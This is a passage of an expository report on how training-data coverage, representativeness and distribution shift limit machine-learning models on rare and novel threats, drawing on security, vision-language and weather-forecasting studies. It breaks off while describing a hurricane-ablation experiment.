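# Training-Data Coverage and Model Performance on Rare and New Threats

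## What representative training data contains, and what it cannot contain

Machine-learning models in security work learn from records of past cases. A malware detector learns from program files that analysts have already labeled malicious or harmless, and a payment monitor learns from old transactions. These records are a sample, collected over a particular period and from particular places. The trained model must then classify new cases, including attacks that were rare in the sample and attacks devised after collection ended. Statisticians studied the gap between a sample and what lies outside it long before machine learning existed, and many of their methods apply here, with the same limits.

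### Learning from a sample

In supervised learning, the standard method for such tasks, each training example pairs an input with a label, for instance a file with the label "malicious". The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs examples through the model, compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Common kinds of example contribute most of the total error, so they determine most of the adjustments. One example among a million has little effect on the parameters. A large model may memorise it, but that reliably helps the model only with near copies.

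Training produces a model that returns an answer for any input, familiar or not. Developers estimate the model's quality on a test set, a part of the collected data that they keep out of training. When training and test cases come from one fixed distribution, theory guarantees that error on a large enough sample will be close to error on further cases from that distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues observed in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that most machine-learning research makes this assumption. The training distribution is the pattern of cases, with their frequencies, that the training data come from, and the guarantee does not cover cases from outside it. If the collected data contain no example of some threat, a test set drawn from them contains none either, so the test score will be the same whether the model would catch that threat or miss it.

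A test set also contains incidental patterns that come from how the data was collected. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with Android apps in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Roughly 80% of the apps in a large archive that researchers commonly use came from Google's own store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners came from Chinese app markets. Careless sampling from the archive therefore yields harmless apps mostly from Google's store and malware mostly from other stores. The team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store, adding 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one and 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store to the other. They then trained and tested classifiers on each.

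Using the features of DREBIN, a well-known detector, the classifier found 96.4% of the malware in the lopsided dataset but only 84.6% in the other. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, differed little (99.4% against 98.0%). One of the five features that counted most towards a verdict of "harmless" was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned to identify which store an app came from, which helped it on the lopsided test set. Arp and colleagues also reviewed thirty papers from leading security conferences and judged that 90% of them suffered at least partly from sampling bias, meaning data that do not sufficiently represent the real distribution.

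### Two meanings of "representative"

The obvious remedy for a skewed sample is a representative one, which laws on AI now also require, but "representative" has several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, started from a list of meanings that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller compiled in 1979. In one, the sample is a miniature of the population, with every subgroup present in proportion to its size. In another, called coverage, the sample includes some of every kind, in whatever numbers, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname it Noah's Ark. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same ambiguity, between data that match a population proportionately and data that suffice for accurate predictions about every relevant group.

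Dataset builders most often appeal to coverage when they explain why their data are representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a 2021 track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to the miniature, though a paper could count under several headings. Ten asserted without justification that their data were representative.

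From here on, data are representative if each kind of case appears about as often as it does in the population the model will serve. Coverage is the range of kinds of case that appear in the training data often enough for a model to learn them, whatever their share of the data.

A representative sample can contain too few rare cases for a model to learn much from. Suppose 99% of a population belongs to one common kind, and ten rare kinds make up 0.1% each. A representative sample of 1,000 holds 990 common cases and one of each rare kind, while an evenly spread sample holds about 91 cases of each kind. Shannon entropy, one of the diversity measures that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend, is about 0.08 for the representative sample and 2.40 for the even one, the maximum for eleven kinds. The even sample covers the rare kinds far better, but it overstates the frequency of each about ninety-fold.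 A model trained on it will overestimate how often rare threats occur and raise too many false alarms, unless its developers correct for the true frequencies afterwards.

Coverage also depends on how finely the cases are divided. A collection of attacks might include each of twenty entry methods, twenty target systems and twenty payloads and still lack most of the 8,000 combinations. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report a similar obstacle with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers who tried to balance the people in it could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures in each group.

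*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers systems that need formal safety approval, states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative without knowing the population's distribution. Security teams usually lack this knowledge because they have no complete count of attacks, and an attack that everyone missed leaves no labelled record.

### Rare, absent and not yet existing

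A rare threat is one that existed during data collection but appears in the data seldom or never. The data may contain a few examples, or it may contain none, either by chance or because the collectors had no source where the threat occurs. Collecting more data, or using better sources, can supply the missing examples. A new threat did not exist during collection, so no sample from that period, however large, could include it.

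Researchers can isolate the effect of missing examples by deleting one kind of case from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on that kind. This report calls the procedure ablation by removal. It does not reproduce everything about a new threat, because the deleted cases come from the same period as the rest of the data and their makers did not design them with the finished model in mind.

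A new malware family may reuse an old encryption routine, so its files may resemble ones the model has seen. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those the training distribution produces, but they need to specify how it differs, such as by date of origin, family, file structure or source. For example, a file can be out-of-distribution by family but have an ordinary structure.

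For rare threats, simple probability gives the scale of the problem. Take a representative collection of a million records and a threat that occurs once in a million cases. The expected number of examples is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The actual number varies. The chance that all million records lack the threat is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. The chance of exactly one example is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. With a single example, the developers can train on it or test on it but cannot do both.

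Suppose there are a thousand threats of that frequency. Together they account for 0.1% of all cases, so a model that fails on every one of them loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. About 370 of them will be missing from the collection, and another 370 will appear only once. Real malware collections roughly follow this pattern, with a few huge families and many tiny ones. With ten times as much data, each threat would have about ten examples on average, and any particular threat would almost certainly appear at least once. Whether ten examples are enough depends on the model and on how closely the threat resembles better-known ones.

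### Estimating what a sample missed

Surgeons face a version of this problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

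*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) sets out the derivation. If a threat makes up a share θ of all cases, the chance that n independent cases all lack it is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ ≈ 3/n. A million clean records therefore do not rule out a threat with a frequency of three in a million. A company with those records that handles a billion events a month could still meet 3,000 cases of the threat every month.

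That ceiling applies to a single threat named in advance. Painsky considers the case where many types are unseen at once. In his example, New Zealand health officials recorded 58 new cancers in 2006 among Māori females under 30. They distinguished 75 types of cancer, 38 of which did not occur in the group that year. For any one of those types, chosen beforehand, the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 5%, but a ceiling that holds for all the unseen types at once must be higher. The usual correction replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/75 and gives about 13%. It requires the number of types, which nobody knows in security. Painsky's alternative does not require that number and gives a ceiling of about 9% for 58 cases.

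All of these are limits on single types. The combined frequency of everything unseen, which statisticians call the missing mass, needs another method. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published one and credited Alan Turing with its central formula. Suppose a naturalist catches N animals and n₁ species turn up exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet caught is then approximately

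n₁ / N.

To see why n₁/N estimates the missing mass, we can treat an animal picked at random from the catch as the last to arrive. It would have been the first of its species only if that species occurs once in the whole catch, and the chance of that is n₁/N. If p is the frequency of each species, the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^N over all species. The expected value of n₁/N is the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is almost the same when N is large.

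Suppose a security team has classified 10,000 incidents by type, and 300 types occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 300/10,000, or 3%, so about 30 of the next 1,000 incidents should belong to types absent from the records. Statisticians call the remaining 97% sample coverage. This figure is generous by the definition of coverage given earlier, because a type counts as covered after one appearance. It also weights each type by its frequency, not by the damage it does. Nor does it determine how many types are missing, since 3,000 types with a frequency of one in 100,000 each would produce roughly the same figures as 300,000 types with a frequency of one in ten million each.

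Software testers already use the Good–Turing estimate. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and security flaws. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each distinct program behaviour as a species and each input as a captured animal. Fuzzing alone cannot prove that a program has no flaws, but the estimate quantifies the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if a campaign has exposed no error, the estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next generated input will expose one. Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs over a cumulative 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates grew more accurate as inputs accumulated, even though a fuzzer's earlier results affect which inputs it generates next.

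*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same count of one-offs to arbitrary facts such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that a base model, meaning one fresh from its initial training on text, will give false answers about at least 20% of such facts. The argument depends on there being no pattern to learn, since a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. Threats are seldom so arbitrary. A new phishing message still has to ask for a password, and that resemblance to earlier messages may be enough for a model to catch it. Missing mass therefore measures how often unseen types will appear, and a model may fail on them much less often than that.

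The estimate is also unreliable when there are few records. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a language model answered the same question fifteen times. The answers fell into six groups by meaning, and three groups had one member each, so the estimated missing mass was 3/15, or 20%. The true value was 21%. If one of those three single answers had instead repeated a more common one, the estimate would have dropped to 13%. A larger sample makes the estimate more stable, but not for every possible population. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass converges on the right proportion for all distributions, unless one restricts what the distribution may look like.

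### Why the estimates stop at new threats and adversaries

Good's animals come from a fixed population, and Painsky's derivation assumes independent draws from one distribution. A species that the naturalist has not caught already lives in the forest and could have walked into the trap, so the number of species caught exactly once, n₁, carries information about it. A threat that does not exist yet has a probability of zero throughout the collection period, so it does not affect n₁. The records are equally compatible with the threat never appearing and with it making up half of next year's incidents.

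Suppose the team with 10,000 incidents closes its records in December, and in January a criminal group releases a new tool that soon accounts for 5% of all incidents. The December estimate of 3% may have been exactly right for the December population. A bigger sample from the same months would have made the estimate more precise but would not have improved it as a forecast. The team could extrapolate from the rate at which new types appeared in earlier years, but that forecast would rest on an assumption about how invention proceeds, which neither the rule of three nor the Good–Turing estimate provides.

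An adversary breaks the assumption of independent draws even when every threat is old. The 3% describes incidents that arrive at their usual frequencies. An attacker who can find out which types a detector misses can send only those, making the share close to 100% for that attacker's attempts. Böhme's estimates are limited in the same way. They apply to flaws within the fuzzer's search space, at the rates at which that fuzzer generates inputs, and someone who builds inputs by hand samples from a different distribution. Arp and colleagues advise researchers to assume, in most cases, an adaptive adversary who studies the particular system and looks for its weak points. More than half of the thirty papers they reviewed had an inadequate threat model in this respect.

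### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Measuring a detector's performance takes more than one number. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real threats the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of real threats it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real threats, and unlike the other measures, it depends on how common threats are.

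Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate checks a million cases, of which one in 10,000 is a threat.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95/10,094, or 0.94%. More than 99 alerts in 100 are false, although the detector is right about 99% of the time. In general, with π for the share of threats, r for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

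precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Overlooking π in this formula is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. Axelsson expected a security officer to ignore a system that raised false alarms much more often than that. Improving the detection rate would not help, because most alerts would still be false. Flagging everything unfamiliar has the same problem. It might well find new threats, but if 1% of harmless activity is unusual on a given day, it produces the 9,999 false alarms in the table.

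Missed threats of a new type are hard to see in the table. Suppose 20 of the 100 threats are of a new type and the detector misses all of them but still catches 95% of the rest. It now finds 76 threats instead of 95. Total alerts fall from 10,094 to 10,075, which nobody watching the queue would notice, and accuracy drops by 0.002 percentage points. The failure shows up only if someone counts misses separately for the new type, which requires finding those cases by other means.

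Research on detectors often reports two summary measures, ROC AUC and PR AUC. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random threat above a random harmless case; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. PR AUC summarises precision at every level of recall, and it falls as threats become a smaller share of the test set. In a simulation with few positive cases, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) reports a ROC AUC of 0.95 for a classifier whose average precision, a common way of computing PR AUC, was 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes many practitioners' view that PR AUC is always better for rare events. It argues that ROC AUC keeps the same meaning at any class balance and that dependence on prevalence may or may not be desirable. ROC AUC is better for comparing detectors across test sets with different shares of threats, but precision at the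 real base rate is the relevant measure for estimating an analyst's workload.

Enriched test sets inflate precision because threats are more common in them than in real use. On a test set that is half threats, the detector from the table has a precision of 99%. A representative test set avoids this distortion, but if one case in 10,000 is a threat, the set needs a million cases to contain a hundred threats. Researchers can instead measure detection on an enriched set and calculate precision by putting the real base rate into the formula, as long as the threats in the set resemble those in real use.

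### When the distribution changes

A difference between the training distribution and the cases met in use is a distribution shift. Write x for an input and y for its label, p for the training distribution and q for the distribution in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard division:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change while the label that goes with any given input stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). A detector that learned on office computers moves to a hospital, where other programs are common.
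- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift: the shares of the labels change while each class looks as it did, so q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Phishing doubles, and the messages stay the same.
- **Concept shift:** the inputs keep their distribution and their labels change, so q(x) = p(x) but q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). Burglars of computer networks take up a remote-support tool that used to signal only an engineer at work.

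Some authors use "concept drift" as another name for concept shift. Malware researchers usually mean any distribution shift that builds up over time, which is how the term is used here. Real changes rarely fit one category. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift and label shift, the most popular assumptions, are insufficient by themselves for common problems, and analyses the two in combination. A new threat can combine all the categories. It changes the share of threats and what threats look like, and if its makers imitate ordinary software, it also makes "malicious" the correct label for inputs that used to be safe.

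How much harm can a shift do? Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit. They call the training distribution with its labels the source (S) and the distribution in use with its labels the target (T). For a classifier h from a family H of possible classifiers, leaving aside an allowance for finite samples,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

Here εₜ(h) is the classifier's error on the target and εₛ(h) is its error on the source. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs. It ignores differences between the distributions that could not affect any classifier in the family. Measuring disagreement doesn't require true labels, so researchers can estimate the distance from unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues also describe a simpler, related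 distance, computed by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse that classifier does, the closer the two distributions are.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier in the family for which that sum is smallest. The proof compares h with h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target cases on which h and h* disagree. That share exceeds the share of source cases on which they disagree by at most ½·d(S, T). The share of source cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the formula.

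λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data alone, however much there is, because it depends on the target's true labels. Suppose the remote-support tool's sessions make up 4% of inputs before and after the burglars adopt it, and every session changes from harmless to malicious. The inputs look the same, so the distance is zero, and a classifier may have a perfect record on the source. But any classifier is wrong about those sessions in one period or the other, so λ is at least 4%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that, because of this term, removing all the divergence between the input distributions may still not be enough. Later theory is more refined but still requires labels. For instance, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) lets each input have a probability of each label, which accommodates mislabelled data and hidden causes.

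The bound is weak for rare threats because it limits only the error averaged over all cases. If the three terms add up to 4%, the detector errs on at most 4% of cases in use. When one case in 10,000 is a threat, missing every threat adds only 0.01% to the detector's error, which is well within the bound. Applying the formula to threats alone, with known threats as the source and new ones as the target, would bound the false negative rate, but this requires a collection of confirmed new threats, which defenders lack. And if the new threats are so different that some pair of classifiers disagrees on all of them and on none of the known ones, half the distance equals 1 and the bound allows any error up to 100%.

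The formula sets an upper limit on error, so a high limit does not mean that a model will fail on unfamiliar cases. The model may do far better than the limit if the features it relies on also apply to those cases. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed what a few labelled target cases add. If a developer trains with weight α on target error and 1 − α on source error, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½·d(S, T) + λ), a bound that shrinks as α grows. In their example of a spam filter moving to a new user, the user labels some messages by hand. With a new threat, someone has to recognise the first cases without the model's help.

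## Image and language models on rare concepts

Image and language models offer the most direct way to measure how performance depends on training examples, because several of the web collections used to train them are public. Much of this work uses CLIP, an image model from OpenAI that learns from pictures paired with the text found with them online. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a goldfish" and returns the closest match. Developers call this "zero-shot" classification because nobody trained the model for that particular test. The model may still have seen many examples of the objects in the test, since a collection of 400 million web pictures may contain thousands of goldfish.

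### Counting concepts in the training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets, the largest with about 400 million image-text pairs. The concepts came from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, two for matching pictures with captions and eight for generating pictures from text. Most were objects, though some were scenes or activities such as brushing teeth. The team searched the captions for each concept's name, ran an automatic tagging program over the pictures, and counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both. Captions alone would have been a poor guide, because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the training set, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

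The team compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Across model types, sizes and tasks, performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its count. More than two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible frequencies. Concept counts also correlated between training sets, at 0.63 to 0.97, although their makers had collected and filtered them in different ways. A second web collection will therefore tend to have few examples of the same concepts as the first.

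Two controls tested whether something other than frequency explained why models did better on common concepts. They might do better only because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. Udandarao and colleagues therefore took 200 million picture-caption pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test data, and repeated the analysis with a model trained on the rest. Performance dropped substantially but still rose with the logarithm of a concept's count. The same relationship appeared in the second control, which used models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions whose creators had deliberately chosen a different mix of concepts.

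The team also built a test set called "Let It Wag!", after the long tail of the frequency distribution. It contains 130,000 pictures spread evenly over 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did much worse on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

### What a logarithmic law implies

Write n for the number of training examples of a concept. The relationship is

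accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(n),

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 100 examples, and b is 10 percentage points.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Extra examples needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

Doubling the examples adds about 3 points at any level, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. Developers need much more data if they can only enlarge the whole collection in its existing proportions. They would then have to expand 400 million pairs to 4 billion to go from 100 examples of one rare concept to 1,000.

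The line cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It also has no value at n = 0, where the logarithm is undefined, so it gives no prediction for concepts absent from the training data, which include every new threat. The line compares different concepts within one model. Using it to predict how accuracy on wormsnakes would change with more pictures of them assumes that wormsnakes differ from dogs only in how often they appear.

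### Whether frequency is the cause

Wormsnakes may be harder to recognise than dogs because they look like many other small snakes. The artificial training set partly answers this objection, since it changed which concepts were common. But Udandarao and colleagues found that image generators often draw rare concepts wrongly, so the artificial examples of those concepts may have been inaccurate as well as few. Experiments that change the training data and keep the test the same provide better evidence.

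*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares language models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about the city of Dante's birth, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is approximate. When the researchers read 300 documents counted this way, 33% contained the answer and another 27% held some relevant information. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly at around ten relevant documents and more than 55% at ten thousand.

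People given the background text showed the opposite pattern. They were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not harder to understand. But reading an answer is easier than remembering one, so Kandpal and colleagues also used ablation by removal. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus, picked 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did far worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first had already answered most of them wrongly.

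The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened the second model's training by the same proportion, which made the model slightly worse in general. That decline is unlikely to explain the large drop on the affected questions, so the deleted documents probably did cause the correct answers. However, the experiment compared only all of the documents with none, so it doesn't show whether accuracy grows logarithmically with the number of documents.

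Image researchers came to the same issue by studying CLIP's robustness, its ability to stay accurate when test pictures come from a different source. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers built by imitating the original procedure, while CLIP loses 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations for the difference: the number of training pictures, the mix of pictures, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and CLIP's training objective, which rewards the model for matching each picture to its own caption.

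They measured effective robustness. If β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted test that is typical of ImageNet-trained models scoring x on ImageNet itself, then a model f has an effective robustness of

ρ(f) = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

Subtracting β keeps a generally better model from being counted as a more robust one. To test the role of captions, the team recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained some models on these pictures with the captions and others on the same pictures with plain class labels, and the captions added no robustness. They also used 15 million other Flickr pictures, on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a model on these pictures alone, then taught it classes by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP, and was about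 as robust.

Fang and colleagues concluded by elimination that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse, but they did not identify which part of the training data was responsible. Earlier studies had shown that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out dataset size as the cause. Prompts and training objectives also made little difference.

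Several standard robustness tests consist of sketches, paintings and other artwork, on the assumption that these "renditions" are unfamiliar to a model trained on photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million pictures, about 16 million, were renditions. To estimate this, the team labelled 19,000 pictures from the collection and used most of them to train a program that separates photographs from renditions. They then trained new CLIP models on 57 million pictures each, with and without renditions, and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

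| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random samples of equal size, whether the training set held 4 million pictures or 57 million. This also limits what Udandarao and colleagues' first control can establish, because removing near-copies of the test pictures leaves other pictures of the same kind in the training data. After researchers removed near-copies from an earlier dataset, at least 6.4% of it was still renditions.

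Still, 17.8% is far better than guessing. The photograph-only model had seen dogs, though not drawings of dogs, and some of what it learned carried over. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A security team that obtains a few samples of an unfamiliar threat may benefit in the same way from a large stock of older, related samples.

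### What weakens the effect

These results date from 2022 to 2024, but newer training data still have a long tail. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one in the complete training corpus of OLMo 3, an open language model. Frequency also still predicts performance. According to *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), models that process both images and text do worse on emotions with less common names, such as contempt. This is only a correlation, and contempt may be hard to recognize on a face regardless of how common the word is. Other recent work has found ways to improve performance on rare material.

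Models can sometimes handle an unseen combination of concepts because they have learned its parts, an ability called composition. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on pictures whose objects all appeared in the training data but never together. The models matched these pictures to captions about as well as they did pictures of familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success, so the rarest object limits performance the most. For two objects with 1,000,000 and 100 examples, the mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. Adding 900 examples of the rare object would raise it to about 31,600, while the same increase would take nine million more examples of the common one.

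Wiedemer and colleagues studied objects that only appear in the same picture, whereas the parts of an attack interact, so their result may not apply to attacks. If it did, the earlier example of twenty entry methods, twenty targets and twenty payloads would require good coverage of 60 parts, not 8,000 combinations. Composition is also unreliable for images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes controlled training runs in which models did worse on new pairings of a known class and a known style than on a style they had never seen. Both kinds of generalization required diverse styles in the training data.

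Developers can also change how often a model sees what they already have. A common method limits the frequent concepts: with a limit of t, a concept that occurs n times, where n is larger than t, gets a sampling probability of t/n, as *PolyGen* (2026) describes. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, repeated rare material as well. They grouped pictures into clusters by similarity and drew from each cluster in proportion to

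(cluster size)^α.

Setting α = 1 keeps the original proportions, and α = 0 samples every cluster equally often. The team used α = 0.2, which turns a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two clusters into about 4 to 1. With the same number of images shown in training, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 46.5% on Let It Wag! and from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet. Sampling every cluster equally did slightly worse than α = 0.2 in smaller trials.

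Both models drew on the same collection of pictures, so this experiment strengthens the case that frequency itself affects accuracy. It also shows that the logarithmic line can shift without any new data. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the 2024 concept count, reports strong results on rare concepts from a related method that assembles each training batch to cover many concepts. Liang and colleagues' best model still scored lower on Let It Wag! (52.0%) than on ImageNet (72.6%), though the gap was smaller than for OpenAI's original CLIP (37.9% and 68.3%). Resampling also cannot supply pictures that the collection lacks.

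Language models have improved on rare facts faster than Kandpal and colleagues expected. They extrapolated from BLOOM and estimated that a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times BLOOM's size, to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could answer questions about it without the passage, in different phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play).

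GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Recall differed much more. The model recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for the obscure facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones, which cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5. So a wrong answer about something rare does not prove that the training data lacked it.

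Many threats are rarer than these facts. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a proxy for frequency, and developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in training, so models are likely to learn even an unpopular page. Small models still fail to store many facts. Google's Gemma 3 models failed to store 85% of facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) added synthetic text because its models, with 163 million parameters, did not reliably learn rare facts from natural text.

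Retrieval makes a model's answers much less dependent on training, because the system looks up documents and passes them to the model with the question. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy improved most on rare facts, and the models, like the human readers, now did best on them. An ordinary keyword search that returned three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, although it found the relevant text somewhat less often for them. *RPDR* (2026) trains a better search component for rare questions and notes that models working from memory tend to confuse rare facts with popular ones. A document collection is much easier to update than a trained model, so retrieval can cover a new threat soon after someone has described it, but not before.

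## Weather models on hurricanes and records they have never seen

Weather forecasting lets researchers study how gaps in training data affect a model when there is no adversary. Hurricanes do not adapt to the models that track them, and the laws of physics are the same in the training period and the forecast. Forecasters also learn the outcome within days, so they can count their misses, which security teams can seldom do.

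Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement and heat of the air, usually on a supercomputer. AI weather models learn from past weather. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. A typical AI model takes the current state of the atmosphere and returns the state six hours later. Running the model 20 times, with each output as the next input, gives a five-day forecast. AI models run far faster than physics-based ones and often have higher average accuracy.

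### Deleting the strong hurricanes

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied ablation by removal to FourCastNet, an AI weather model with public code. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. The team measured their strength by air pressure at sea level, which is normally about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) and is lower in stronger storms.

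The team prepared five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

| Training set | Samples removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25% of the data) |
| Random control | Equally many, at random, but none with a strong cyclone |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Those below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
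| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Those below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa cut removes roughly Categories 3 to 5. Each sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so deleting a hurricane also deletes the weather everywhere else at that moment. The random control matches the set without strong cyclones in size and mix of seasons, which separates the effect of losing hurricanes from that of losing a quarter of the data.

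A model's results also depend partly on the random parameter values it starts training with. The team therefore trained five models on each set, 25 in total, and each took about a week on four high-end processors. The team tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which it treated as Category 5. It ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states for each storm, giving 20 × 5 × 51 = 5,100 forecasts per training set.

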